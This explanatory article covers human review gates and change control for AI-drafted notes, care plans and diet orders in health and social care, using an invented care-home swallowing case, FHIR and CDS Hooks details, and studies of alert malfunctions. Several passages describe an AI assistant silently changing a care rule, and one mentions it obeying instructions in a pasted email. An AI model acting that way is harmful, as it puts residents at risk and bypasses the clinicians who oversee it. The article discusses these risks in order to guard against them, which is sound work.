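# Human review gates for AI suggestions in health and social care

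## What review gates are meant to keep apart

Hospitals, clinics, care homes and social work teams now use AI systems to write some of their visit notes, letters, replies to patients and record summaries. Some products also draft care plans or medicine orders. Most of these systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and generates text. A review gate is a step that stops an AI suggestion from taking effect until an authorised person approves, edits or rejects it. In the simplest kind, a doctor reads a draft note on a screen, corrects it and files it.

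Health authorities treat a review step of this kind as a condition of using these tools. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the UK medicines and devices regulator, tells hospital boards that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving the software's output before anyone relies on it for patient care.

### Drafts, instructions and rules

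An AI draft is text or an action that an AI system proposes, and it has no authority until an authorised person accepts it. An approved instruction is an order, care-plan entry or message that an authorised person has accepted and that staff or patients may act on. The two can have the same wording, so a carer who reads "Give with food, twice daily" cannot tell from the text alone whether an authorised person has accepted it.

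Some approved instructions are finished once staff carry them out, as with an order for a single blood test. Others stand. A care rule is a standing instruction that governs later care, and it can cover one person or many. An entry in one woman's care plan about how she must sit at meals is a rule for one. Rules for many include:

- protocols, which fix the procedure for a condition or task;
- order sets, which bundle orders that clinicians usually place together;
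- standing orders, which let staff start a test or treatment whenever a patient meets stated criteria;
- alerts, which make the record software show a warning under set conditions.

A mistake in a care-plan entry can harm one resident at every meal until someone notices, while a mistake in an order set can harm every patient whose clinician uses that set.

A silent change is a change to a care rule, or to how staff or software apply it, that no authorised person knowingly approved. A change is still silent if a nurse presses "approve" without realising that doing so changes a rule.

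### What assistants produce, and who may approve it

The most familiar assistants are ambient scribes, which record a consultation and write it up. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, they can also summarise the consultation, draft referral and patient letters, attach clinical codes, fill in parts of the health record, and suggest actions such as a referral. *Understanding the AI Wave* (Biro and Salvador, 2025), a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes an imagined heart patient whose doctor answers his message with an AI-generated reply, reads an AI-generated summary of his history before the visit, and gives him an AI-generated discharge summary afterwards. Biro and Salvador describe these as current capabilities, though perhaps no single institution uses all of them.

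NHS England expects voice tools to move on to ordering medicines and diagnostic tests. Vendors are already adding order entry and inbox management to their scribes, according to *Ambient AI Tools*, a personal teaching site and so a weak source.

Social care has the digital records that such tools need. A UK government press release of December 2025, *Digital revolution in care saves millions of admin hours*, said that four in five care providers were using them. The Access Group, a software supplier, advertises automatic drafting of care plans from up-to-date information about the person, and claims in its marketing that the drafts are accurate.

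The effect a draft would have determines who may turn it into an instruction. The professional who held the consultation normally approves the visit note. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that professionals in England must check and correct a scribe's output before adding it to the record, and that harder cases such as translation need extra validation. The clinician who sends a reply to a patient must approve it.

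Under the US hospital rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a practitioner whom state law authorises to write orders must sign drug orders, except those for influenza and pneumococcal vaccines that staff give under a physician-approved policy. Standing orders, order sets and protocols cover many patients, and a hospital may use them only if its medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leadership have approved them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). The American Medical Association (2026) describes the same approval and adds that such orders need clear criteria for starting them and prompt authentication by the responsible practitioner.

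The person who writes a care-plan entry may not be the one who made the recommendation in it. According to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care in England, speech and language therapists usually assess and treat dysphagia (difficulty swallowing), and the care plan should include the current recommendation on food consistency. The care home writes the therapist's recommendation into the plan. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Heathfield House Nursing Homes Ltd (21 010 725)*, for instance, a home received a therapist's advice that a resident needed an easy-chew diet and updated his care plan to match.

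Local practice can give care staff more discretion than that. Solent NHS Trust's *Recurrent coughing on food/fluids* allows homes to move a struggling resident to a more heavily modified texture without a therapist's confirmation, provided they document what they did and why. If the cause was a passing illness, they may try the previous texture again when the resident recovers. "Authorised person" therefore has no fixed meaning across care homes, and a home must decide who has that authority before any software can enforce it.

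*Reducing and managing the risk of choking in adults* (Health Service Executive, Ireland, 2025) illustrates a properly made change. A resident whose plan requires him to sit fully upright at meals asks to have supper in bed because he is tired by then. The nurse explains the risk, records the conversation and, with his consent, brings in the therapist. The care team agrees to serve supper 30 minutes earlier, updates the plan and tells the relevant staff. Everyone who needs to know can find out what changed, who agreed to it and why.

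### A resident who is "eating normally"

In this invented example, a speech and language therapist has assessed the swallowing of a woman in a care home and recommended minced and moist food. This is level 5 on the international scale, which runs from 0 for thin drinks to 7 for regular food and is reproduced in Wirral Community Health and Care NHS Foundation Trust's *Patient Safety Alert!* (2021). The home has entered level 5 in her care plan, which the kitchen works from. An AI assistant summarises the carers' daily notes for each new shift. This week the carers wrote that she finished her lunches and that her appetite is back to normal, which the assistant summarised as "eating normally".

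The comment is fair if it refers to her appetite, but a cook or a new carer could easily think it refers to the texture of her food, which would be dangerous.

Vague diet wording was harming people well before anyone used AI to write it. NHS Improvement's *Resources to support safer modification of food and drink* (2018) identified seven reports over two years in which patients appeared to have been significantly harmed because of confusion over the term "soft diet"; two of the patients died. It estimated that around 270 similar incidents caused low harm or none. One patient with documented dysphagia was given a "soft diet" lunch of mince and peas, and staff later suctioned peas out through the patient's breathing tube. In Ireland, services reported more than 3,000 choking incidents and near misses between 2020 and 2024, 20 of them fatal. The HSE's examples of recurring themes include regular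 food being given to people on a soft and bite-sized diet.

The phrase in the summary can change what the woman eats in at least three ways.

**The summary overwrites the care plan.** Suppose the software can write to the record as well as read it, and updates the diet entry from the latest summary. It replaces "minced and moist" with "eating normally", and the kitchen sends up a regular meal. A nurse may well have approved the summary first as an account of the week, without knowing that she was also approving a new diet. This risk makes it useful to ask suppliers, as NHS England suggests, whether the user has manual control over what the product writes into other systems.

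**Staff treat the summary as the instruction.** Here the care plan doesn't change. A carer reads the summary out at handover, an agency worker who has not opened the plan hears "eating normally", and the woman gets a regular lunch. Anyone who audits the plan afterwards will find the correct diet in it. Law firm Leigh Day describes an inquest into a similar case that did not involve AI. A care assistant had not read a resident's care plan and had relied on a colleague's word that he did not need help to eat.

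**Changing a template default affects every resident.** Someone at the supplier or the home might make what looks like a minor edit to the summary template, so that the diet line reads "regular" whenever the recent notes don't mention texture. Carers have little reason to record the texture every day when it is already in the care plan, so "regular" now appears for many of the residents who most need a different diet. A nurse checking one summary at a time sees a plausible line about one person, not the change to the template.

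A review gate on the summary's wording would not reliably stop any of these problems. To prevent the overwriting, someone with authority over the woman's diet has to approve the new care-plan entry as a change of diet. To prevent the handover problem, staff need a working rule that they take diets only from the plan. For the template, someone has to intervene before the edit goes live.

*Margaret Taylor* (Ollivere, 2025), a coroner's report, describes the death of an 80-year-old care-home resident with dementia and dysphagia after the home changed her diet without a new assessment. A therapy assessment on 9 September 2024 had placed her on a level 5 diet. In October the home took her off it without documenting a reason and told all staff in a WhatsApp message. On 8 November her husband, who believed the restriction had been lifted, brought in a chicken wrap and fed it to her, and she choked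 and died.

Staff had not checked the food, although the home's policy required it. Ollivere could not say that a check would have made a difference, because staff might have allowed the wrap for a resident who was no longer on the modified diet. No AI was involved, but the same problem would arise if an AI summary silently changed a dietary rule, because staff could check food carefully against the wrong rule and still let the wrong meal through.

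### The failures a gate should stop

- Hallucination: the draft contains something with no basis in the source material, such as a swallowing reassessment that never took place.
- Omission: the draft lacks relevant information, as when a summary reports a good appetite and leaves out the level 5 diet.
- Outdated information: the draft repeats something that used to be true, such as a texture the therapist has since changed.
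- A suggestion read as an order: staff act on a draft, or a passing remark in one, as if an authorised person had approved it as an instruction.
- An unapproved change of rule: a care-plan entry, template or protocol changes although nobody with authority over it decided to change it.

One error can fall into several of these categories. "Eating normally" starts as an omission rather than a hallucination, because it has a basis in the carers' notes, and it causes harm when somebody reads it as an order. NHS England also warns that a scribe can mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. A reviewer who only looks for invented content could pass this error, because the patient did say the words.

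People cause these failures too. In *Terence Manning*, another coroner's report, Cousins (2024) found that carers had carried over entries for a pureed or soft diet from other residents' records into those of a man who was on neither. In a case that CQC prosecuted in 2017, a home took six weeks to update a man's records after a swallowing assessment, and the update left out how staff should support him to eat. He later choked on his porridge. According to CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, AI adds untrue information presented authoritatively as fact, and mistakes that may come to light only after someone suffers harm.

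### Why "a human is in the loop" settles little

Suppliers and policymakers often answer these worries by saying that a human is in the loop, but the phrase can mean different things. Log my Care, which sells care-record software, uses it to describe, among other things, its own staff designing and testing features before release. That may be good practice, but those staff will never see the summary about the woman on the level 5 diet.

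A member of care staff who reviews the actual draft may still be unable to detect an error or stop it. Detecting an error requires the right information and enough training to use it. A carer who sat with the woman at lunch can confirm that she ate well but may not know about the therapist's assessment. The therapist would spot the problem at once but may never see the summary. CQC lists staff lacking the training or confidence to check outputs as one of the risks of AI in care.

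Qualifications do not make up for missing information. In *Joan Whitworth* (Hetherington, 2025), a coroner examined a swallowing assessment that relied on a care-home worker's verbal account. The assessor had neither watched Mrs Whitworth eat nor looked at her care records. The assessment led to a normal diet of easy-chew foods that avoided difficult textures, and Hetherington thought it possible that fuller information would have led to a modified diet or other precautions. A chef also told the inquest that they had not known breaded fish was unsuitable for that diet. Mrs Whitworth choked to death on a meal that did not comply with her plan.

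To stop an error, a reviewer must see it in time and have the authority to act. A nurse who opens the summary after lunch can recognise the mistake too late to prevent the meal. A junior carer who sees it in time may have no way to block the change, or may not feel entitled to do so.

The AHRQ brief describes the clinician as the "final filter" for AI output. It points out that this arrangement assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, but they are not always, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough.

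## How an AI suggestion becomes an approved instruction

A review gate needs more than a screen where a nurse can press "approve". Its software must store AI drafts separately from the instructions that staff follow, and keep the current instruction in force until someone with the right authority changes it. Health-record standards already include most of the features this requires, but they also permit several ways to bypass these safeguards, which each hospital or care home has to switch off itself.

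### One diet entry, step by step

The woman in the earlier example is on level 5 (minced and moist) food, and her carers have been writing that her appetite is back to normal. Suppose the assistant can now draft care-plan entries as well as summaries, and the home lets the nurse in charge approve a diet entry provided it matches a current recommendation from the speech and language therapist.

1. The assistant reads a week of carers' notes and drafts a new diet entry: level 7, regular food. The software saves this as a separate record and leaves the level 5 entry untouched.
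2. The software labels the new record as an unapproved AI draft. The kitchen's screen does not show it at all.
3. The draft goes into the nurse's review queue with a deadline. A carer's queue would be the wrong place for it, because carers have no authority over texture.
4. The nurse opens the draft beside the current entry, the notes that the assistant used and the therapist's last assessment. She needs the assessment most, since nothing in the carers' notes would reveal the mistake.
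5. She rejects the draft, gives "no new swallowing assessment" as her reason, and asks the therapist to visit.
6. The therapist reassesses the woman and recommends level 6, soft and bite-sized food. The assistant drafts an entry from the therapist's letter but words it as "soft diet". The nurse replaces that phrase with the exact level and approves the entry.
7. The software releases the level 6 entry to the kitchen and the handover sheet, and ends the level 5 entry in the same operation so that two diets are never in force together.
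8. The audit trail keeps both drafts, the rejection and its reason, the nurse's edit, and the time of each decision.

The nurse might also never open the first draft. If she is on leave for nine days, the woman could get a chest infection and go into hospital, and a colleague clearing the backlog could then approve a suggestion based on how the woman ate before she was ill. So the draft needs an expiry rule. For example, the software could withdraw it after three days, or immediately if anyone changes the care plan or adds a new assessment.

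Before the draft expires, the software should alert a deputy and then the manager, and it should never treat silence as approval. For a draft that relaxes a diet, leaving the old entry in force is usually safe. But if carers had written that the woman coughed through three meals and the assistant had proposed a more modified texture, an unread draft would leave her on food that she may be unable to swallow safely. That draft needs a deadline measured in hours and probably a phone call. In homes that follow Solent's practice, staff could make the change themselves.

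### Intent and status

HL7 International, a standards body, publishes FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records. In FHIR, a "request" is a record used to ask for something to be done for a particular patient, and *NutritionOrder* is the type of request used for diets. Every request has an intent code, which shows how much authority it has, and a status code, which shows whether it is in force.

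HL7's *RequestIntent* (2023) defines a proposal as a suggestion made by a person or a thing, with no intention to ensure it happens and no authorisation for anyone to act. A plan includes that intention but does not authorise others to act. An order authorises action. A directive is a legally binding instruction written by a patient or a related person.

An AI suggestion usually has the status "active" before anyone has approved it. HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a guide to turning clinical guidelines into software, gives a finished suggestion the intent "proposal" and the status "active", meaning that it is complete and ready for someone to accept or reject. The status "draft" means that it still needs information. A kitchen screen that picked out every "active" diet record would therefore show the assistant's level 7 suggestion as if it were the woman's diet.

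| Intent | Status | Meaning for the resident's diet | Should the kitchen act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Draft | The suggestion still lacks information | No |
| Proposal | Active | The suggestion is complete and awaits a decision | No |
| Plan | Active | Staff intend the change but have not authorised it | No |
| Order | Draft | The nurse has prepared the entry but not released it | No |
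| Order | Active | The nurse has authorised the entry | Yes |
| Order | Revoked | Someone has withdrawn the authorisation | No |

In HL7's *Example NutritionOrder/texturemodified (Narrative)*, a sample record for a texture-modified diet has the intent "order", the status "active" and the name of the doctor who ordered it.

HL7's *Clinical Order Workflows* makes the intent code permanent, so software must not turn a proposal into an order by editing the code. It has to create a new record that refers back to the proposal, which keeps the assistant's original wording available for comparison with what the nurse approved. The rule also means that an assistant with permission to edit its own proposals cannot turn one into an order.

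HL7 splits creating an order into two operations. The software first copies the proposal into a draft order and shows it to the user, who can edit it. When the user confirms, the software checks that the proposal is still active, saves the order and marks the proposal as completed, all in one transaction. If the diet proposal expired while it was open on the nurse's screen, the check fails and the old entry stays in force. She can also put a proposal on hold while she waits for the therapist, and nobody can turn it into an order until someone resumes it.

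The home's software should revoke a proposal as soon as the nurse rejects it, because HL7 treats the two actions separately. The originator normally revokes a request because it no longer applies, while rejection is the recipient's refusal. In the guide's pseudo-code, a rejection changes the status of the task used to request a decision, but the proposal stays active. If the software copied this literally, the night nurse could still approve the level 7 suggestion after the day nurse had rejected it. The software can also revoke proposals that expire, since FHIR has no "expired" status and HL7 gives expiry as a possible reason for revoking an order.

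### Where the standard leaves room for shortcuts

FHIR does not require a human decision at any of these points. HL7's guideline guide allows software to skip the plan and order stages "with the appropriate authority", so a proposal can lead straight to an order or even to the action itself. The guide's pseudo-code checks intent and status but not who is making the call.

HL7's *Pattern Request*, the common template for request records, lists devices as possible requesters, alongside practitioners, patients and organisations. FHIR also has a "reflex order", which software generates from an earlier authorisation and its first results. A laboratory might use one to run a confirmatory test after an abnormal result. This can be sensible, because someone authorised the first step, but it means an instruction can be recorded as an "order" without a person having looked at it.

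FHIR also does not restrict what users may change. HL7 notes that a generic server could let someone alter the patient, the authorised action or the quantity on a completed request. It lets each server enforce stricter rules and expects most organisations to need them. The codes could change too, because HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* permits changes in release 6 that are incompatible with release 5, the current version.

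### Labels and the audit trail

HL7 is also developing a standard label for AI content. The latest build of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, which is not an authorised publication, requires software to put the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") on every record that AI has influenced, even in only one field. The label doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result, so the nurse's approved level 6 entry would carry the same label as the rejected level 7 suggestion. If a home used AIAST to mark drafts, staff would soon learn to ignore it, so the home's screens need to show intent and status as well.

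FHIR has a record called Provenance for the history of an entry. In the guide's fullest example, the Provenance record for a follow-up care plan lists the AI system as author and a human as verifier, along with the clinical records and the prompt that the AI received. The same structure would suit the woman's diet entry. But the guide makes Provenance optional, so a home that wants this history has to require it from its supplier.

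An earlier build of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* suggested that readers may be able to rely on AI output with less scrutiny if a human has verified it. That depends on how well the human checked, but the "verifier" entry is the same whether that person clicked through in a hurry or carefully compared the output with the therapist's letter.

AuditEvent, a separate FHIR record, is meant to log events such as a user opening, changing or deleting a record. It could show whether the nurse opened the therapist's assessment before she approved the diet, which a "verifier" entry alone could not. It would not normally preserve what her screen displayed, so if the software shows reviewers a shortened version of a draft, the home needs to keep that version too.

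### Suggestions that users accept, and actions that apply themselves

An assistant may run as a separate service outside the record system. HL7's *CDS Hooks* is a standard for connecting such services. The record system calls the service at set points in a clinician's work, such as opening a chart or signing an order, and the service should answer within about half a second. It returns "cards" for the user to read, which can include suggestions that the user accepts or rejects.

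The answer can also contain systemActions, which are changes that the service proposes the record system apply automatically. They have the same format as the changes inside a suggestion, but the user does not see them on a card, and the record system decides whether to apply them. According to the change log for HL7's *CDS Hooks*, version 2.0 added them. Version 2.0.1 is the current release, and HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026) shows that version 3.0.0 is being prepared.

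Automatic application has reasonable uses, such as returning insurance coverage information, which a proposal on HL7's issue tracker recommends. But the same mechanism could replace "minced and moist" with "regular" in a diet order without giving anyone a card to reject. A home can prevent this by configuring its record system to refuse every systemAction that affects a care rule.

When an ordinary suggestion updates a record, the service sends the entire new version of the record, not just the fields that changed. A suggestion can also bundle several actions, and a user who accepts it accepts all of them. A button marked "Change texture to level 6" could therefore also delete the line about thickening the woman's drinks. For users to know what they are approving, the software has to compare the old and new versions and highlight every difference.

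CDS Hooks does not solve the problem of unread drafts either. If a user ignores a card, the record system does not report this to the service, partly because the user may still act on the card later. HL7 recommends removing old cards when the service returns new ones, and has asked implementers how to balance performance against the risk of outdated guidance. The home still needs a review queue in which each draft has an owner and a deadline.

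### What the assistant's account can do

Write permissions are the most dependable way to separate drafts from instructions. The assistant gets its own account on the record system. That account can read the carers' notes and the care plan and create proposals, but it has no permission to create or activate orders. The nurse's account can create and activate orders, and the kitchen's account can only read active ones.

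In FHIR, a diet proposal and a diet order are the same type of record with different intent codes, so a general permission to create diet records would let the assistant create orders as well as proposals. The server has to check the intent code each time the assistant writes a record, and refuse anything but a proposal.

CDS Hooks includes part of this arrangement. When a record system gives a service direct access to records, it issues a token limited to that service and the current user. HL7's example token expires after 300 seconds and only allows the service to read patient details and observations. The service can never have more access than the user, but that limit is not strict enough for a review gate, because the nurse can approve diets and a service with all of her rights could approve them too. The same problem arises if an assistant works in her browser under her login, because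 the server cannot tell its clicks from hers.

IHE's *Medication Prescription and Dispense (MPD)*, a draft from a group that specifies how to apply health-data standards, allows only the party that created a medicine order to modify it. Pharmacists and patients who want a change send that party a request. An AI assistant can have the same role as the pharmacist, able to request a change but not to make it.

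An easier option is to write "Never change a care plan without a nurse's approval" in the prompt, the written instructions the model receives with its task. A capable model will probably comply most of the time. But if its account can still make the change, the rule depends on the model interpreting it correctly every time. The model might take "nurse happy for her to have normal dinners" in a carer's note as the approval it needs. It might follow text in an email pasted into the record as if it were a command, or the supplier might switch to a new model that handles the wording differently. If the account lacks permission to change care plans, the server refuses the change in all of these cases.

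An assistant without permission to change the diet can still write "diet updated to regular" in a summary, and a carer may believe it. A prompt rule helps prevent such false statements, as does a summary template that copies the diet directly from the active order. Permissions also won't help if the nurse approves the wrong diet.

### Design choices and their costs

Much of a gate's effect on that nurse comes from smaller decisions about the screen and the queue. In a home with 40 residents and two drafts per resident each day, a nurse who spent one minute reviewing each draft individually would need 80 minutes a day. Approving drafts in batches would save most of that time, but the nurse could miss one diet change among thirty routine notes. A workable compromise is to allow batch approval only for drafts that cannot alter a care rule.

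Default buttons also save effort. CDS Hooks lets a service mark a suggestion as recommended, and the record system may preselect it. Preselection is a poor default for a texture change because the user has to act to avoid the AI's choice. Leaving the options unselected adds a click to every draft, including the correct ones.

Requiring staff to give reasons for rejecting a suggestion can also push them toward approving it. Under CDS Hooks, a service can supply a list of reasons for dismissing a card, which the record system should offer to the clinician, but accepting a card needs no reason. The reasons help suppliers find out what their product gets wrong, but if a care home makes them compulsory, rejecting a suggestion takes more work than accepting it. For a diet change, the home could instead let staff reject with one click and require a link to the supporting swallowing assessment to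 approve. Staff under pressure may attach any assessment to get past the screen, so the software should at least check its date and the level it recommends.

Risk tiers direct more attention to drafts that could do more harm, but assigning the tier is difficult. In CDS Hooks the service labels each card "info", "warning" or "critical", so a system that has misinterpreted the carers' notes may also mislabel the importance of its suggestion. A fixed rule based on what the draft would change is safer, with anything that alters a diet, a medicine or an allergy going to the top tier, however routine its wording. A weekly summary changes no record, so this rule would miss the phrase "eating normally" in one unless the home also sends every summary that mentions food or swallowing to closer review. Each addition to the top tier makes it less useful for directing attention. These settings also apply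 to every resident, so they need the same version control as other shared rules.

A second reviewer takes extra staff time, and a night shift may not have one. A second review is also less protective than it looks if both reviewers see the same incomplete screen, or if each assumes the other has checked. The second reviewer adds most when they know something the first does not, so one therapist is more useful than two extra nurses for reviewing the woman's diet.

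Marking gaps in the data helps staff notice omissions, which are easy to miss because nothing on the screen shows them. A summary that includes the line "No texture recorded in this week's notes; care plan specifies level 5" is much safer than one that doesn't mention texture. But software can only mark the gaps that someone has thought to define, and if it marks a dozen in every summary, staff will stop reading them.

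### A published example: reports on chronic disease

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these choices for doctors who send feedback to patients with long-term conditions. The system can prepare text but cannot approve or send it. Google's g-AMIE has a similar limit, as it withholds medical advice until a physician has reviewed it.

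An LLM drafts each report from medication lists, readings from home devices and a short dialogue with the patient. For every topic, it describes what happened, why it matters and what to do next, in that order. It also notes any missing data. The doctor reviews the whole report on a single page, with each chart beside the sentences it supports. The doctor edits sentences in place, ticks a box to confirm the medicines, chooses a follow-up interval and presses a button to approve and export the report.

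The system also sorts cases into urgent, attention and stable. The LLM makes a first estimate, which simple rules can then adjust. If the patient has missed a critical monitoring task, such as a daily blood pressure check for hypertension, the case becomes urgent whatever the other signs. Doctors still choose the order in which they review cases, so an urgent flag does not guarantee that anyone opens the report in time.

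Three physicians tried the system on 24 reports, of which 14 were classed as urgent, 8 as attention and 2 as stable. They scored each report from 1 to 10 on twelve measures, with 5 representing their usual manual practice. The average score was 4.86. Accuracy about adherence scored highest, at 5.25, and recommended interventions lowest, at 4.42, which suggests that the model was better at describing what had happened than at proposing what to do. The physicians estimated that they changed 8.3% of the content on average. They raised one minor concern, which they corrected, and no safety-critical issues.

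The low editing rate could mean that the drafts were good or that the physicians missed errors. Zhang and colleagues did not plant errors to distinguish the two explanations, so the pilot does not measure what share of errors physicians catch. Each physician also scored only eight reports, and no report had more than one score, so the differences between physicians could come from the reports they happened to get.

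The physicians reported no clear saving in time either. Their ratings of time and effort, which were impressions rather than timings, averaged 4.79, not significantly different from the baseline of 5. One of the three gave a score of 4.00, significantly worse than manual practice. Zhang and colleagues call the result an "accountability paradox". They argue that the physicians felt they had to check all of every report, even when the draft was accurate, because they remained responsible for it. That is plausible, but a pilot this small can't rule out simpler explanations, such as unfamiliarity with a new screen.

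Suggested remedies include section-by-section approval and selective checking guided by the model's confidence. With section-by-section approval, a doctor would still see every sentence, but with selective checking, nobody would read a hallucination that the model had rated as certain.

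## How changes to shared care rules are controlled

Changes to shared rules, such as the template default that filled in "regular" for residents on modified diets, need change control because a review gate on individual drafts will not catch them. Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to propose, test, approve, number and, if necessary, reverse a change to a shared rule, template, prompt or model.

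Hospitals needed change control long before they had LLMs, and much of the evidence on how it fails comes from alerts that did not use AI.

### Where a shared rule can change

Suppose someone removes a kidney test from the order set for a heart drug. A doctor opens the set, sees a sensible list and signs it, because she is reviewing only the orders shown. A protocol edit can have the same effect if it removes the step where staff would have ordered the test. A missing alert is even harder to spot because there is nothing to review.

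An AI assistant adds more places where a rule can change, and the people who approve its drafts may have no access to them.

The prompt is a shared care rule. A manager who wants to save nurses some reading might add "keep summaries under 100 words". This changes what the model leaves out for every resident, even though it looks like a matter of style. It most affects long summaries, which tend to belong to the residents with the most health problems.

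Many assistants also look up local documents before they write. If someone uploads a new diet policy and leaves the old one in the folder, the model may draft from either. Most organisations treat uploading a file as office work and would not think to ask a therapist first.

Stored memory, the notes that some assistants keep from one session to the next, is harder to control. A nurse might tell the assistant, "No need to mention texture, it's in the plan," meaning only one resident's summary. If the assistant stores the remark as a general preference, it will leave texture out of other residents' summaries too, and she will have made a care rule without knowing it. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, argue that continuous adaptation without oversight makes a system's behaviour harder to reproduce and complicates accountability. They recommend logging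 an assistant's evaluations of its own work and tying them to update policies that the organisation has set in advance. The paper is an opinion piece without data, but its advice fits this case. Memory about one resident can stay with that resident's record, while anything more general should go to change control as a proposal.

Finally, the supplier may replace the model without changing the prompt. The new model may write better summaries on average but interpret "back to normal" differently. If the contract provides for "the latest version" rather than a fixed one, the home also does not choose when the change happens.

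### Alerts that stopped without anyone deciding

Alerts are the easiest shared rule to study, because record systems can log each time one appears. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One concerned amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that commonly causes thyroid problems. An alert reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which still checked for 40.

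Nothing seemed wrong at first, because patients already on amiodarone kept the old code and still triggered reminders, and new patients were not due one for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the feature and the alert failed to appear for his test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day. His team estimated that 9,774 of about 33,300 expected alerts had not fired. The number of patients affected was probably smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

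Another reminder, to test two-year-olds for lead, malfunctioned for 850 days. Someone had added conditions on gender and smoking status, apparently by accident, and left both without a value. The software treated each as false, so the alert could not fire. The team estimated that 176,708 alerts were lost, again counting repeats. The change log that staff kept by hand showed no edits since 2006, and a fault in the automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of edits, so the team restored old backup tapes to see what the rule had been.

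The other two failures produced too many alerts, and users reported them almost immediately. After one software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. Staff notice errors this obvious, but they rarely notice when an alert is missing.

That is a problem for hospitals that rely on staff to report faults, as many seem to. Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, who are responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and six had found them by reviewing reports on alert performance. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident. The 29 had answered an email to a professional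 mailing list, so the figures do not give a rate for hospitals in general.

The Brigham had built its own record system, so it was unclear whether commercial products were any better. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) plotted five years of activity for 226 alerts at Oregon Health and Science University. Twenty-one had odd patterns. Four of these were malfunctions that neither users nor analysts had noticed, eight had other explanations, and the team could not classify the remaining nine.

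Two of the alerts failed without anyone editing their rules. Staff switched a flu-vaccine alert off after each season, and in two years nobody switched it back on. An alert about missing height measurements, which matter for chemotherapy doses, was tied to a clinic department that no longer existed in the software. In a third case, someone had added to the list of medicines that would suppress an alert for heart patients. That should have made the alert rarer, but it began to fire at least twice as often. Years later, the pharmacy specialists involved could not explain the increase.

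Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, gathered 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites. In 31, the rule had worked properly at first and failed later. Users had reported 37 of the 68. In 33 cases the alert fired when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it didn't fire when it should have. Failures of this second kind are probably under-represented, because the collection relied so much on what people had noticed. The table gives some of the causes. Its right-hand column is an analogy, not a finding.

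| Cause | Cases, of 68 | A similar mistake with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone built a sound design incorrectly | 14 | A wrong number typed into a prompt |
| The design itself left something out | 11 | A template with no instruction for notes that don't mention texture |
| A new code or term arrived and nobody updated the rule | 10 | A prompt that still uses the home's old diet terms |
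| The record software had a defect | 10 | A fault that cuts off long records before the model receives them |
| The rule changed or broke on its way from testing to live use | 7 | A tested prompt pasted incompletely into the live system |
| Someone edited a component without knowing that other rules used it | 1 | One policy document that feeds several templates |

Lists of codes keep causing problems. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) described nine failures involving the route by which a patient takes a medicine. For example, an alert meant for an inhaled steroid can also fire for the nasal spray if nobody has limited the alert to the inhaled route.

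### A controlled change, step by step

Suppose a group of care homes wants its summary template to copy each resident's food texture from the care plan, so that the model no longer infers it from carers' notes.

1. A named person writes a proposal that sets out the change, the reason for it and the residents it could affect.
2. The group gives the template an owner, perhaps its lead speech and language therapist, who answers for it as long as it is in use.
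3. The owner compares the old and new versions line by line, along with any prompt, code list or document that the template depends on.
4. An analyst who did not build the new version runs both versions on the same past notes and lists every resident whose diet line differs.
5. People with authority over the care approve or reject the change after looking at those differences.
6. The group gives the new version a number and an effective date, and the software stamps both on every summary, with the versions of the prompt and model.
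7. The owner watches a few counts each week, such as how many diet lines read "regular".
8. If a count jumps, the owner restores the previous version and traces every summary that the faulty one produced.

The test on past cases deserves the most care. A random sample may include very few residents who are on a modified diet and whose notes never mention it, so the analyst has to select them deliberately. Templates that were not meant to change need a test run too. In the lead-screening case, Wright and colleagues suspect that the editor had meant to alter a different rule, and at the time the hospital did not retest rules that were supposed to stay the same.

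An LLM can also word the same summary differently on each run, so one run without errors is weak evidence that later runs will be correct. Even if 300 test summaries contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 400 residents with a summary each day, that would mean about four wrong diet lines a day.

Monitoring can be partly automatic. Kassakian and colleagues tried control charts, which flag a count when it strays from its usual range. The method suited 154 of the 226 alerts. It caught 18 of the 19 anomalies in that group that a reviewer had spotted by eye, but it also flagged 44 alerts that he considered normal. Somebody has to look into those false alarms, but without such monitoring, an alert at the Brigham stayed silent for three years.

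Rolling back the template does not correct the summaries that staff have already read or the entries that nurses have already approved from them. The owner can use the version stamps to find the residents affected.

If a home requires all eight steps to correct a spelling mistake, staff will edit templates without telling anyone. A shorter route for harmless changes makes sense, but it should still include the automatic test run, because people are poor judges of what is harmless. The upgrade that led to mammogram recommendations for a baby was a code clean-up that the hospital had considered low-risk, and it produced an estimated 859,000 surplus alerts.

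### What the standard records about a rule

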